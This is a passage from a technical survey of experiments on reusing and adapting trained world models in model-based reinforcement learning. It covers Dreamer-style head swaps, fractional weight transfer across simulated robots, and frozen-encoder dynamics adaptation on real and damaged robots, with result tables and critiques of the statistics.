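Only some of these failures seem to count against head swaps. DreamerV3 never reliably learned the original task in Sokoban or the large MiniGrid, so its failure there is weak evidence about transfer. The frozen version also failed in the other three environments, which are a fairer test.

The most informative comparison is with the unsupervised variant, which also had frozen dynamics and relabelled data but usually adapted. A frozen model can therefore hold enough information for the new goal. One plausible reason for DreamerV3's failure is that the relabelled data contain very few rewards, because the old policy always headed for the other room. An ordinary reward head has to learn the goal's location from those few examples, while a head that predicts reward from a handful of properties has much less to learn.

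Tamassia and colleagues also used their model to plan by tree search, without any training on the new task. With 256 simulated expansions per move, the search solved 75.6% of test episodes with full supervision and 69.6% with partial supervision. The same search in a perfect simulator solved 79.3%, so using the learned dynamics lowered the success rate by 3.7 and 9.7 points respectively. The search failed more often when goals were far away. On the hardest task in the large MiniWorld, neither version of the model succeeded in any of its nine episodes.

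Full supervision of the named properties requires the true coordinates at every step of the first task, which a simulator provides but a camera doesn't. With partial supervision, the model may learn to predict a supervised location everywhere, which would produce false rewards once that location becomes the goal. Tamassia and colleagues added a penalty for overconfident predictions to prevent this.

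### Which parts are worth keeping

After exploring, an agent has a policy and a value head as well as a world model. Rajeswar and colleagues tested which of these help on a new task. They pretrained DreamerV2 without rewards for 2 million frames on each of three simulated robots (a two-legged one, a four-legged one and an arm called Jaco). They then trained it on four tasks per robot, with 100,000 frames per task. They repeated this with seven exploration methods and with random actions.

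- **World model:** keeping it and training it further gave by far the largest improvement.
- **Value head:** keeping it made results consistently worse. It had learned to predict exploration bonuses, which differ from task rewards in both scale and meaning.
- **Policy head:** keeping it helped a little with the two-legged robot and a lot with the four-legged one, but did harm with the arm.

The legged robots earn some reward for almost any sensible movement, so a policy that already moves a lot is a good starting point. The arm earns reward only close to a target, and the exploration policy tended to move it far away. To check this explanation, Rajeswar and colleagues varied the size of the rewarded area around the target. The smaller this area was, the more an agent with a fresh policy outperformed one that kept the old policy.

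They then kept only the parts that helped. Scores below are percentages of what DreamerV2 achieves after 2 million frames on the task itself.

| Agent, after 100,000 frames on the task | Score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 from scratch | 28% |
| Plan2Explore | 77% |
| Plan2Explore, keeping only the helpful parts | 83% |
| The same, with short-range planning when acting | 89% |
| The same, with a different exploration bonus | 94% |

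The last agent's exploration bonus is the KL divergence between the model's forecast and its encoding of the next image. For one robot and its four tasks, this agent needs 2.4 million frames in total, while four single-task agents need 8 million. This reduction is the practical reason for reuse, and it grows with the number of tasks.

In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) asked the same question about a variant of MuZero. Their agent could learn about the new reward only by acting, because they did not relabel any data. It explored Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, for 150 million steps and then had a million steps to pursue the game's 22 achievements.

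The pretrained agent scored 16.4, while the same agent trained from scratch scored 4.4. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining, because DreamerV3 scores 14.5 from scratch with the same million steps. Resetting one group of parts at a time showed that the dynamics model and the old policy both contributed, while the old reward and value heads made no visible difference.

Walker and colleagues suggest that agents such as Plan2Explore, which transfer only the model, could gain by transferring the policy too. Rajeswar and colleagues' results with the arm are evidence against making this a general rule. MuZero also uses its policy differently. The policy only proposes moves, and a search checks them against the new reward, so a poor proposal does less harm. Both groups agree that the old value head isn't worth keeping.

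### Whether the model can stay frozen

Rajeswar and colleagues found that the dynamics model usually needs further training even when only the reward changes, although in theory it should not. They gave an agent a reward head trained in advance and let it plan with the pretrained model, with no practice on the task. It did better than DreamerV2 trained from scratch for 100,000 frames, but practice improved it a great deal.

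They also measured how much the model's forecasts along an expert's trajectories changed during that practice, freezing the image decoder so that latent vectors would keep their meaning. On tasks where the forecasts changed more, the untouched model tended to do worse relative to the updated one (a correlation of −0.62). This fits the idea that exploration leaves gaps in the places an expert would go, although a correlation over twelve tasks can't prove it.

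A driving experiment gives more support for freezing the world model. In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) pretrained DreamerV3 with a disagreement bonus for 500,000 steps in one town of CARLA, a driving simulator. They then froze the world model, including its continue head, and trained a new reward head and new task policies for 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes of driving. For comparison, they trained DreamerV3 on each task for 510,000 steps. The table gives the share of routes that the agents completed without an error.

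| Task and agent | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following, frozen model | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Lane following, DreamerV3 on the task | 100% | 89.0% |
| Collision avoidance, frozen model | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Collision avoidance, DreamerV3 on the task | 92.1% | 88.4% |

The frozen model matched or beat the specialists in most cases, but the setup made the tasks easier for it. During exploration, an episode ended as soon as the car hit something or crossed a lane marking. Because the agent collected bonuses for as long as it kept driving, it had good reason to avoid both errors, which are the ones the new rewards penalize. The exploration policy already completed about 76% of routes in the training town. Khanzada and Kwon call this zero-shot transfer, but they ran the old policy without swapping any heads. The new task policies also started from the old policy's weights, so the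 results don't show how much the frozen model contributed by itself.

The observations were also simple, because every pixel in the images was already labeled as road, vehicle or another such category. The agent had no brake.

### When exploration misses what the task needs

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, testing 24 exploration methods on the same DreamerV3 agent. It trains a reward head and task policy without letting their gradients update the world model. On 25 DeepMind Control tasks, with joint readings as input, many of the methods matched an agent that had trained on the task. On Craftax, a fast reimplementation of Crafter, the best method reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's performance after 5 million steps.

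The difference arises because moving in varied ways covers most of what matters in a control task, but not in Craftax. There, the agent must gather wood before making a tool and make a tool before mining stone, so large parts of the game stay out of reach unless exploration happens to complete the earlier steps.

Image reconstruction generally gave better zero-shot results than two methods that predict features instead, though one of those methods transferred well when the input was joint readings. The advantage of reconstruction is roughly what the theory predicts when the future reward is unknown.

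A little training on the actual task changed the Craftax result considerably. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience, gave the agent fresh heads and trained everything on 500,000 steps of the task. The best agent scored 15.8, against 5.9 from scratch. An agent trained from scratch needs about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. The exploration took 5 million steps, so for one task the method uses more steps in total than training from scratch. If a second task gained as much, the totals would be about equal.

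They also varied how long the new heads trained inside the frozen model before practice began. For a two-legged robot, more imagined training helped both before and after practice. In Craftax, it raised the zero-shot score only up to 50,000 updates, and it made the agent worse at learning from practice afterwards. At 500,000 updates, this harm was large. Keller and colleagues think the policy became committed to the parts of the game that the model knew. Longer imagined training after a head swap can therefore hurt later learning, even though it takes no new interaction.

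*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit in MiniHack, a set of dungeon games where the agent may have to fetch a key to open a chest. DreamerV3 agents that reused a world model from Plan2Explore exploration did not consistently beat agents that started from scratch. Agents that reused a world model did beat them when a vision-language model had guided the exploration towards scenes it rated as interesting.

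### When more than the reward changes

Two of these studies also changed the environment slightly. Rajeswar and colleagues say the main limitation of their benchmark is that pretraining and fine-tuning use nearly identical environments, so they also pretrained on normal robots and fine-tuned on altered ones, with delayed actions, noise and different leg lengths. With mild and medium changes to the four-legged robot, the pretrained agent scored higher after 100,000 frames of fine-tuning than an agent trained from scratch for a million frames. A pretrained model can therefore adapt to some changes in the robot's body, provided it can keep learning.

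Transfer was harder when the objects were new. Walker and colleagues let their agent explore ten Meta-World tasks, then trained it on five others with the same robot arm but new objects. It was ahead of an agent trained from scratch only for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. On RoboDesk, where only the reward changed, the pretrained agent learned faster, especially on tasks with several steps, but ended at the same level as an agent trained from scratch. Walker and colleagues suspect that in Meta-World only knowledge of how the arm moves carried over, and that this was not enough.

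## Experiments that use a trained model as the starting point for another task or robot

A world model that learned how one robot moves will mispredict how another moves, and replacing its heads won't fix that. The usual remedy is to copy some of the trained weights into a new agent and continue ordinary training in the new environment. Experiments test whether this agent learns faster, or ends up performing better, than one that starts from random weights.

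### Six simulated robots and a fifth of the old weights

Sasso and colleagues tried this with the first Dreamer on six tasks in PyBullet, an open-source physics simulator. In four tasks, a legged robot must travel as fast as it can towards a point one kilometre away. Hopper has one leg, Walker2D has two, HalfCheetah has a front and a back leg, and Ant has four. The other two tasks are swinging up a single pendulum and a double pendulum.

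They first trained one agent on two, three or four of these tasks at once, for two million steps. A policy head has a fixed number of outputs, so they padded the shorter action vectors with entries that did nothing. They collected one episode of each task in turn, and the agent had to identify the task from the images.

They then moved its weights to a task it had never practised. They reset the parts tied to the actions, kept the encoder and the rest of the dynamics model, and used a mixture they call fractional transfer for the last layers of the reward and value heads:

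$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{random}} + 0.2\, W_{\text{old}}$$

Because the last layer is linear and the layers before it keep their old weights, the new head's first outputs are about a fifth of the old head's, plus some noise. If the old value head output 100 for an upright robot and 10 for a fallen one, the new one starts near 20 and 2. The order of the states stays the same, but the errors are much smaller if that order is wrong.

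All the weights stayed trainable, and each new agent trained for a million steps. Each table entry gives the average score over the whole run, with the standard deviation, for three runs.

| New task | Two old tasks | Three old tasks | Four old tasks | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1982 ± 838 | 1967 ± 862 | 1773 ± 748 | 1681 ± 726 |
| Hopper | 1911 ± 712 | 5538 ± 4720 | 1702 ± 1078 | 1340 ± 1112 |
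| Walker2D | 1009 ± 1254 | 393 ± 813 | 200 ± 807 | 116 ± 885 |
| Single pendulum | 731 ± 332 | 740 ± 333 | 731 ± 302 | 723 ± 364 |
| Double pendulum | 1209 ± 280 | 1299 ± 254 | 1235 ± 284 | 1194 ± 306 |
| Ant | 1124 ± 722 | 1052 ± 687 | 898 ± 616 | 1589 ± 771 |

The best result was on Hopper, where the transferred agent averaged about four times the score of an agent trained from scratch. But the spread across the three runs is nearly as large as the average, so perhaps only one or two of them scored well. When Sasso and colleagues added the single pendulum to the pretraining tasks, the Hopper average fell back to 1702.

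On the single pendulum, reuse made almost no difference, and all the agents finished within a few points of each other. On Ant, reuse hurt performance in every case. Over the last 100,000 steps, the Ant agents that reused a model still scored 1556 to 2021 points, compared with 2463 for training from scratch.

To test whether the fifth of the old weights mattered, Sasso and colleagues also ran every combination with the last reward and value layers completely reset. The fractional version had the higher average in 11 of the 18 combinations and the lower one in 7, mostly by margins far smaller than the spread. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the fraction gives significantly better results on almost all tasks.

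With four old tasks, increasing the fraction from 0 to 0.5 gave Hopper averages of 1263, 3300, 1702, 3341, 1451 and 3246. It is hard to see why a real effect would rise and fall repeatedly.

The reset version is more relevant to reuse because it is closer to a plain head swap. Excluding Ant, it beat training from scratch in 14 of 15 combinations. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the encoder, the dynamics model and the earlier layers of the heads, with a smaller contribution from how the last layers are handled.

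### The same recipe with nine runs

In *Multi-Source Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sasso, Sabatelli and Wiering (2022) repeated the test with nine runs per task, always transferring from four old tasks. They also added a second method, meta-model transfer.

The second method transfers nothing from the old dynamics models. The researchers first train an agent on Hopper and the single pendulum, then freeze its encoder and use that encoder in every other agent. They train a separate agent on each of four old tasks and freeze its reward head. The new agent's reward head receives the latent state and the predictions of the four frozen heads. Training can increase the weight of a useful prediction and reduce the weight of an irrelevant one to zero.

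| New task | Fractional transfer | Frozen reward heads as extra inputs | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1490 ± 441 | 1882 ± 390 | 1199 ± 558 |
| Hopper | 3430 ± 2654 | 4025 ± 3404 | 2076 ± 2417 |
| Walker2D | 1637 ± 2047 | 847 ± 1533 | 676 ± 1101 |
| Single pendulum | 761 ± 68 | 705 ± 79 | 667 ± 121 |
| Double pendulum | 1235 ± 130 | 1198 ± 100 | 1184 ± 89 |
| Ant | 681 ± 591 | 1147 ± 922 | 1148 ± 408 |

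Both methods had better average results than training from scratch on five of the six tasks, and that consistency is the best evidence for them. Most of the individual gains are weak. If the spread is a standard deviation across the nine runs, the gains from fractional transfer on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D are each only a little over one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The loss on Ant is about two standard errors, and the clearest gain, from the frozen reward heads on HalfCheetah, is about three.

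Fractional transfer from four tasks to Walker2D averaged 200 in the first paper and 1637 in the second, which also shows that three runs can establish little.

Using frozen reward heads has two complications. The shared encoder had already trained on Hopper and the single pendulum, so on those two tasks the new agent's encoder had already seen images from the task for up to two million steps. The method also takes many training steps, because the encoder and the four old agents together use six million steps to help a new agent that trains for one million.

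It is a little surprising that the old heads help at all. The frozen encoder keeps the image features the same, but each agent trains its own recurrent network on top of them, so the latent states may not represent quite the same things as the ones the old heads were trained on. The old heads may still help because the legged robots look alike and have nearly the same goal.

### Why copied reward and value layers can hurt

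Sasso and colleagues also tried copying the whole reward and value heads for HalfCheetah, with two, three and four old tasks and four runs each. The agents hardly seemed to learn. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since the last layers had fitted the old tasks so closely that they would have had to unlearn them first.

This may take so long because of how Dreamer trains its value head. The reward head learns from the recorded reward for every stored step, so it can correct its errors fairly quickly. The value head learns mostly from its own predictions, and with the first Dreamer's settings each round of training removes only about a tenth of the error in the old values.

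Meanwhile, the policy head trains on the inflated values and steers the agent toward states that used to be good. The agent then collects its new data there, so the model learns little about other states. Using a fifth of the old weights reduces the initial error to a fifth, which could be why the fractional version avoided this problem.

Sasso and colleagues copied the two heads together, so their experiment can't show which one hurt performance. It was more likely the value head, because Rajeswar and colleagues found that keeping an old value head consistently hurt performance.

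The fraction 0.2 also has a precedent in supervised learning. Sasso and colleagues note that Ash and Adams found it worked best when they shrank a trained network's weights and added noise before training it further. In Sasso and colleagues' own tests, the best fraction varied with the task, so anyone using the method would probably have to tune it.

### One robot arm, several goals

The results are cleaner when the robot stays the same. *Imagined Value Gradients* (Byravan, Springenberg et al., 2019) reported one of the most literal head swaps in the literature, a few months before the first Dreamer appeared. Its agent, IVG, is a close relative of Dreamer. It encodes observations into a latent state of 128 numbers, predicts future latent states, and trains a policy by backpropagating through imagined trajectories. But its dynamics are deterministic, and its trajectories are only five steps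 long.

Byravan and colleagues used a simulated scene with a red block, a blue block and a robot arm with a gripper, filmed by two cameras. After training an agent on one goal, they copied its encoder, latent dynamics and image decoder to an agent with a new goal. The new agent's policy, value and reward heads started from scratch, while all the copied parts continued training.

The experiments used two kinds of source model. One was trained on a single task, stacking the blue block on the red one. The other was trained on five tasks at once: reaching for, moving, lifting and stacking the blue block, and reaching for the red one.

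- **Lifting the red block.** The agent with the single-task model learned about twice as fast as one from scratch.
- **Stacking the red block on the blue one.** The model from five tasks learned about three times as fast as an agent from scratch, and about 1.5 times as fast as the single-task model.
- **Moving both blocks to fixed positions.** Only the agent with the five-task model succeeded. The reward doesn't change until a block moves, so the agent gets no hint that it should reach for one.
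- **Lifting or stacking with a yellow cube or ball on the table.** The five-task model again learned about three times as fast as an agent from scratch, although it had never seen a yellow object.

Byravan and colleagues also tested transfer with a model-free agent, MPO, by copying all but the last layer of its policy and value networks. On lifting, IVG with a copied model learned about four times as fast as MPO, whether or not MPO started with copied weights. This suggests that the useful knowledge was in the model of the blocks and the arm, and that the behaviour learned on the earlier task helped little.

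They also tested other ways of using the copied model. Planning by search did worse on lifting and failed at stacking, possibly because the search exploited errors in the model. REINFORCE used 100 imagined trajectories per update and about 25 times the computation. It needed around 15,000 episodes to learn stacking and still did worse than the pathwise gradient.

That goes against the idea that REINFORCE suits a head swap because the new reward head only has to get the values right. However, this setting probably favours the pathwise gradient, because the model is deterministic and the rewards for lifting and stacking rise smoothly as the gripper approaches the block.

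The main limitation is that the arm, the table and the cameras never changed. The new tasks changed the reward and introduced a few new objects but kept the same physics, and in theory, reuse should work under those conditions. Byravan and colleagues also did not test a frozen model, so their experiments can't separate what the old weights already encoded from how quickly they adapted.

### From easy goals to hard ones, and back

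Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, tested transfer between goals of different difficulty for the same robot. They designed their agent, CausalDreamer, for environments where observations arrive several steps late. It follows DreamerV3 but divides the random part of the latent state into pieces, one for each group of joint readings, such as positions or velocities. The pieces exchange information through learned weights when the agent encodes an observation.

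In these experiments, the weights of a world model trained on one task were the starting point for training on another task in the same family. The families were a two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run, an arm that had to reach an easy or a hard target, and a hopper that had to stand or hop. The agent received joint measurements, not images.

Over five runs per task, agents that started from copied weights generally learned faster than agents trained from scratch, whether they moved from an easy task to a hard one or the reverse, and their final scores were usually no worse. The gain was larger when moving from easy to hard. Some agents moving from hard to easy needed a short adjustment period first, which makes sense if the training data for running contained very little of the robot standing still.

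CausalDreamer's world model includes the reward and continue heads, so these were apparently transferred with the rest. The harm that Sasso and colleagues saw did not appear, but CausalDreamer's tasks are much more similar to each other than theirs were. All rewards in this benchmark lie between 0 and 1, and the walking reward already includes staying upright, so an old reward head is partly right from the start.

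The experiment can't show that the causal structure makes the model transferable, because Zhao and colleagues compared CausalDreamer with and without transfer but never copied the weights of an ordinary DreamerV3 in the same way. Given what happened with IVG, an ordinary model might have done just as well.

### Moving only the environment

In *Learning Behaviors through Physics-driven Latent Imagination*, Richard, Aravecchia and colleagues (2021) split Dreamer's world model so that a new robot in the same surroundings would not have to relearn them. One part represents the environment, for example as camera images or laser scans, and the other describes the robot's own physics. They moved the environment part from a boat to a wheeled rover and adapted only the physical model that the agent uses in imagination. They ran their real-world experiments on a boat.

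The idea suits field robots because it is often easier to write down or measure how a vehicle moves than to model everything it might see. It depends on cleanly separating the vehicle from the world, and a shoreline looks much the same whether the robot is on the water or beside it.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *BRICKS-WM*, tried to learn the boundary instead. Their model divides the latent state into a part for the agent and a part for the background, and gives each its own dynamics:

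1. The agent's part moves forward using only its own state and the action.
2. A small network turns the agent's new state and the action into a short signal of four numbers, the interface.
3. The background's part moves forward using its own state and the interface. It never receives the action or the agent's state.
4. The image decoder draws the agent and the background separately and lays one over the other.

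For a new task, the encoder and the background part come from the old model, and the recurrent core of the background dynamics stays frozen. The agent's dynamics, the interface, and the reward and continue heads start from scratch. A small adapter in front of the frozen core does nothing at first but can learn to correct the new agent's signals.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works if the new agent's interface signals have the same distribution as the old agent's did in comparable situations, because the frozen background then gives the same predictions. This is almost true by definition, since the same inputs give the same outputs, but it is a useful way to put the problem. To push different agents towards similar signals, they penalise the interface for departing from a standard normal distribution. Training was unstable without the penalty, and the agent did worse at running when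 the penalty was too strong.

The method was tested on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with images as input. The table gives the scores after 500,000 steps on the new task.

| Source of the frozen background | Walker: walk | Walker: run | Cheetah: run | Hopper: hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: walk | – | 746 | 722 | 321 |
| Walker: run | 940 | – | 566 | 97 |
| Cheetah: run | 780 | 318 | – | 249 |
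| Hopper: hop | 653 | 309 | 598 | – |
| None (DreamerV3 from scratch) | 958 | 636 | 821 | 281 |
| None (TD-MPC2 from scratch) | 952 | 662 | 455 | 194 |

Only two of the twelve transfers scored higher than DreamerV3 trained from scratch, and both started from the walking task. The gain was clear for walking to running, but for walking to hopping it was within the noise, since scores vary by about 100 points. The worst transfers, such as those from the cheetah or the hopper to running, reached only half the score of an agent trained from scratch.

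The baselines also use different algorithms, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reusing a model from the effect of the new design. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their model does about as well as DreamerV3 when both start from scratch.

A more basic problem is that the frozen part models the background, which in these tasks is mostly a floor that scrolls past as the camera follows the robot. When Zhang and colleagues checked this by feeding a wave into one of the four interface numbers, the floor in the imagined video moved up and down. The robot's body and its contact with the ground are much harder to predict, and the new agent has to learn them again, even when the task changes from walking to running and the body stays the same.

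The split also lets the agent move the background but gives the background no direct way to affect the agent. If a robot pushes a heavy box, for example, the box should slow it down, but the agent's part of the model has to pick this up indirectly from the images. Zhang and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for reusability and say the split may not suit scenes where objects push back strongly.

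### What predicts negative transfer

Transfer failed most clearly on Ant. Resetting the last reward and value layers didn't help, with averages of 897 to 1070 against 1589 from scratch. Transferring frozen reward heads without copying any dynamics did about as well as training from scratch. The copied dynamics model is therefore the most likely cause, and Sasso and colleagues also blame it. Ant moves freely in three dimensions, while the three other legged robots stay in a vertical plane, so the old model had never learned about turning or falling sideways.

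The Ant agents started badly and never caught up, even after a million steps of further training. A network already fitted to one set of data may be slower to fit another. In reinforcement learning the agent also chooses its own data, so a poor model trains a poor policy, which then collects poor data for the model.

Irrelevant source tasks may also do harm. In the three-run experiments, Hopper and Walker2D did worse when the single pendulum was added to the source tasks, which Sasso and colleagues read as interference from useless information. That trend may not be real, since the Walker2D average changed so much when they ran more seeds. They also found that the pendulum tasks gained from a mixture in which only one source task was related.

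Similar dynamics are not enough for transfer if the old training data were too narrow. The single-task IVG model was trained on the same arm and blocks but still failed when both blocks had to move to fixed positions. In BRICKS-WM, the hopper scored 321 points with a background learned while walking and 97 with one learned while running, although the robot and floor were the same. The main difference was probably how fast the floor scrolled.

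It would be useful to know all this before training for a million steps. Sasso and colleagues mention an automatic measure of how similar two tasks are, but it assumes that the tasks have the same states and actions, so it can't be used when the robot changes.

A quicker check would be to record a few episodes of the new task and measure how badly the old model forecasts them. Rajeswar and colleagues' results give some support for this, since their model, before further training, tended to do worse on tasks where its forecasts later had to change more. No one has tested whether this forecast error also predicts harm once training continues. With a new body, the error would be large even for a good source model because the weights on the action inputs start out random, so the agent would need a little training on those inputs before the error was informative.

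For Ant, Sasso and colleagues suggest applying the fraction to the dynamics model as well, so that only part of the old physics carries over, but they had not tried this.

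## Experiments that keep the reward head and adapt the dynamics

When a robot's wheel jams or its floor turns slippery, the physics changes but the task doesn't, so it makes sense to keep the reward head and retrain the latent dynamics. This is the reverse of a head swap, but both methods are vulnerable where the latent state connects an old network to a new one, because a head gives sensible outputs only for latent states like those in its training data.

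The toy agent on the line has its target at position −1, and a load halves each of its steps. With the old model it scored −0.65. Suppose it now relearns the dynamics as s′ = s + a/2, which requires no new rewards, and keeps the old reward head, −(s′ + 1)². The best step becomes θ = −1.2, the agent lands on −0.6 and then −1.2, and it scores −0.2, the same as without the load.

Suppose the encoder also keeps training and ends up encoding every position 0.5 higher than before. The reward head still gives its highest reward to a latent value of −1, which now stands for position −1.5. The agent lands on positions −0.9 and −1.8, and its total reward is back at −0.65, although its dynamics are now perfect.

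### Pretraining in simulation, adapting on the robot

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) pretrained a world model in simulation and then adapted only its dynamics on real robots. Their method, SimDist, is closer to TD-MPC2 than to Dreamer. It has no image decoder, and the robot plans at every step by scoring hundreds of candidate action sequences.

In simulation, they first trained an expert policy with access to the simulator's true state. They generated data with this expert and with earlier, worse versions of it, and added bursts of random noise to the actions, so that the model would also learn what happens after a mistake. Only about 36% of the data for the robot arm came from expert actions without added noise. The simulator supplied the rewards, and the expert's value function supplied the targets for the value head.

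On the real robot, the encoder and the reward, value and policy heads stay frozen, and adaptation is a loop:

1. The robot acts by planning with the current model and stores its observations and actions. It records no rewards.
2. The frozen encoder turns each stored observation into a latent state.
3. The dynamics network trains to predict those latent states from the earlier ones and the actions.

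Levy and colleagues argue that the old heads can be somewhat wrong about the real world and still be useful, because planning only requires them to rank states correctly. In a peg insertion task, a state with the peg near the hole should score higher than one with the peg far away, both in the simulator and in the laboratory. The effect of a motor command is much more likely to differ between the two.

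They tested this on two tasks for a robot arm, inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg, and two for a four-legged robot. The four-legged robot had to cross a Teflon-covered slope with slippery plastic on its feet, and soft memory foam that the simulator did not model. The table gives the number of successful crossings in 15 attempts. The adapted agents used about half an hour of real data per task.

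| Agent | Slippery slope | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained world model, no adaptation | 0 | 5 |
| Policy copied from the expert, no adaptation | 3 | 4 |
| SimDist, dynamics adapted | 14 | 15 |
| IQL, policy fine-tuned | 0 | 6 |
| RLPD, policy fine-tuned | 0 | too unstable to test |

IQL and RLPD are model-free methods that started from the copied policy. They used the same learned reward head as SimDist, so a better reward signal can't explain the gap between them and SimDist. On the slope, fine-tuning made the copied policy worse. After adaptation, SimDist's error in predicting a separate slope crossing fell from 0.076 to 0.019, and the model correctly forecast that a front foot would slip.

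On the arm tasks, SimDist typically reached about twice the success rate of the best alternative. The gap widened when the objects could start anywhere in a 35 cm square instead of a 2 cm one.

### Unfreezing the encoder

Levy and colleagues then repeated the peg task with more of the model trainable. When the encoder could change, performance collapsed completely because the frozen reward and value heads received latent states outside their training distribution, as in the toy example. Unfreezing the value head also hurt performance badly, because the agent had to relearn long-term consequences from a small amount of real data and forgot what it had learned in simulation. The researchers did not unfreeze the reward head, since the real robot had no detailed rewards to train it on.

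This is the most direct evidence that a head depends on the encoder it was trained with, but it doesn't mean that an encoder must never change. In SimDist's adaptation phase, no image loss or reward loss constrains the encoder, and the heads cannot adapt when it changes. In Byravan and colleagues' experiments with the robot arm, the encoder kept training after the transfer without trouble because new heads trained alongside it on new rewards.

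A frozen encoder must also already work in the new environment. Levy and colleagues checked this by training a separate network to reconstruct real camera images from the latent states. Although the encoder had trained only on simulated scenes, its latent states held enough information to reconstruct the real ones.

That ability came from broad pretraining. In simulated tests, the full method succeeded in 90% of attempts at the peg task and 85% at the table leg. When pretraining used the same amount of data from the expert alone, those rates fell to 10% and 5%. Adding an image-reconstruction loss to the full method lowered its success rates to 32% and 21%, though it slightly helped the walking robot. Levy and colleagues had randomised textures and lighting, and they suspect that reconstruction filled the latent state with these details.

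The last result goes against the usual argument for Dreamer's image loss, but SimDist's encoder only had to serve one known task. An encoder that learned to represent only the peg, the hole and the arm may be a poor starting point when adding a head for another task.

### A small correction on a frozen Dreamer-style model

Even with the encoder frozen, retraining a whole dynamics network on little data risks overfitting. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, avoided this by also freezing the dynamics and learning a small correction to them. Their model is a modified DreamerV3 that keeps the original heads, categorical latent state and policy training method. The main difference is that it has no recurrent state h, so the encoder sees only the current observation and the heads read only z.

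The corrected forecast, which they call ReDRAW, is

$$p(\hat z_t) = \text{softmax}\big(f(z_{t-1}, \hat\sigma_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) + \delta(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)$$

Here f is the frozen dynamics network, which outputs a score for every class of the latent state, and σ̂ is the previous forecast. The correction δ is a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Suppose one latent variable has two classes, and f gives them scores of 2 and 0, which makes the first class 88% likely. If the new physics makes the second class more likely, δ can add −2 and 2, which swaps the probabilities. Where the old physics still holds, δ only has to output zero.

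To train δ, the agent encodes real observations with the frozen encoder and minimises the KL divergence between that encoding and the corrected forecast. This step doesn't use rewards. The agent then retrains the policy and value heads in imagination, using the old reward head.

Lanier and colleagues changed the physics of four DeepMind Control tasks by adding wind to one, adding a constant torque to another, and reversing the effect of every action in the other two. Pretraining took 9 million environment steps, with Plan2Explore guiding exploration. Adaptation used a fixed set of 40,000 decisions, or 80 episodes, from the changed environment.

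ReDRAW reached high scores and kept them through 3 million training updates. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, or of DreamerV3, sometimes helped at first but always overfitted eventually. The versions that fine-tuned every part overfitted soonest, even though only they received rewards from the changed environment. The experiment closest to training from scratch trained a new dynamics network, as small as ReDRAW's correction network δ, on the target data with the encoder and heads still frozen. It did worse than ReDRAW, whether or not it also received the original dynamics model's prediction as an input.

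The 80 episodes came from an expert that could already do the task under the new physics, and a user with a broken robot is unlikely to have such an expert. Data from random actions was only occasionally enough, and the correction could also overfit when trained on 10,000 expert decisions instead of 40,000.

The real-robot test is more realistic in this respect. A small wheeled robot had to follow a lane, and a person drove it for about 17 minutes to collect 10,000 steps of data. ReDRAW stayed much closer to the middle of the lane than the unadapted model, while DreamerV3 failed both with and without fine-tuning. When Lanier and colleagues also reversed the robot's controls, ReDRAW was the only method that completed laps.

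Reversing the controls is a drastic but simple change, and the researchers expect that a small correction may not capture complicated changes from so little data. The model also needs observations that show the full state, so they added speed readings to the camera images.

### The same repair on DreamerV3

This repair is harder in DreamerV3 because the dynamics network computes the recurrent state h, which is also an input to the encoder and the heads. Retraining the recurrent network therefore changes the heads' inputs even if the encoder's weights stay fixed. The KL loss pulls the forecast towards the encoding but doesn't require h to keep its old meaning.

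Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) seem to have run into this problem in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*. They pretrained DreamerV3 agents for 20 million simulated steps under varied physics and then damaged the simulated robots. A rover's front wheel locked, a spacecraft lost three of its 12 thrusters, and a robot arm's screwdriver bent by 15 degrees. The agents received only the robot's own sensor readings and information about the target or the bolt, with no images. For 60 minutes of simulated operation, each agent updated its recurrent network and its forecast while the encoder and the heads for observations, reward and continuation stayed frozen. Each agent retrained its policy in imagination.

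The policies trained on undamaged robots failed badly on the damaged ones. The adapting agents recovered quickly at first, then became erratic and performed worse, especially on the spacecraft and the screwdriver. An agent that also received the true rewards nearly matched one retrained from scratch on the damaged robot, so the damage did not make the tasks impossible.

Orsula and colleagues think the latent states drifted away from those the frozen reward head was trained on. They had already cut the world model's learning rate to a tenth, which evidently was not enough. They plan to try small adapters that limit how far the dynamics can move. The explanation fits ReDRAW's success without a recurrent state, but Orsula and colleagues did not measure the drift, and each of their results comes from three runs from one pretrained model.

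### Two recent tests outside the Dreamer line

In *JEPA-TTT* (October 2026), Zhang, Ye and colleagues come closest to combining a head swap with a change of physics. Their world model has a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict the latent state of the next image without reconstructing the image. They pretrained one model per task on 3,000 episodes without rewards, then froze the encoder and fitted a reward head to examples labelled with the task's score. After that, they changed the physics and trained only the dynamics predictor, on 500 episodes without rewards.

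The experiments used four simulated tasks, each with two changes to the physics. In the block-pushing task, for example, one change turned every commanded movement by 90 degrees, and the other made the block slide sideways when pushed. The table gives scores between 0 and 1, with a slash separating the scores for the two changes. The last column gives the scores of a new model and reward head trained on 3,000 episodes of the changed physics.

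| Task | Old physics | New physics, model frozen | New physics, dynamics adapted | Trained from scratch on new physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 0.27 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.63 |
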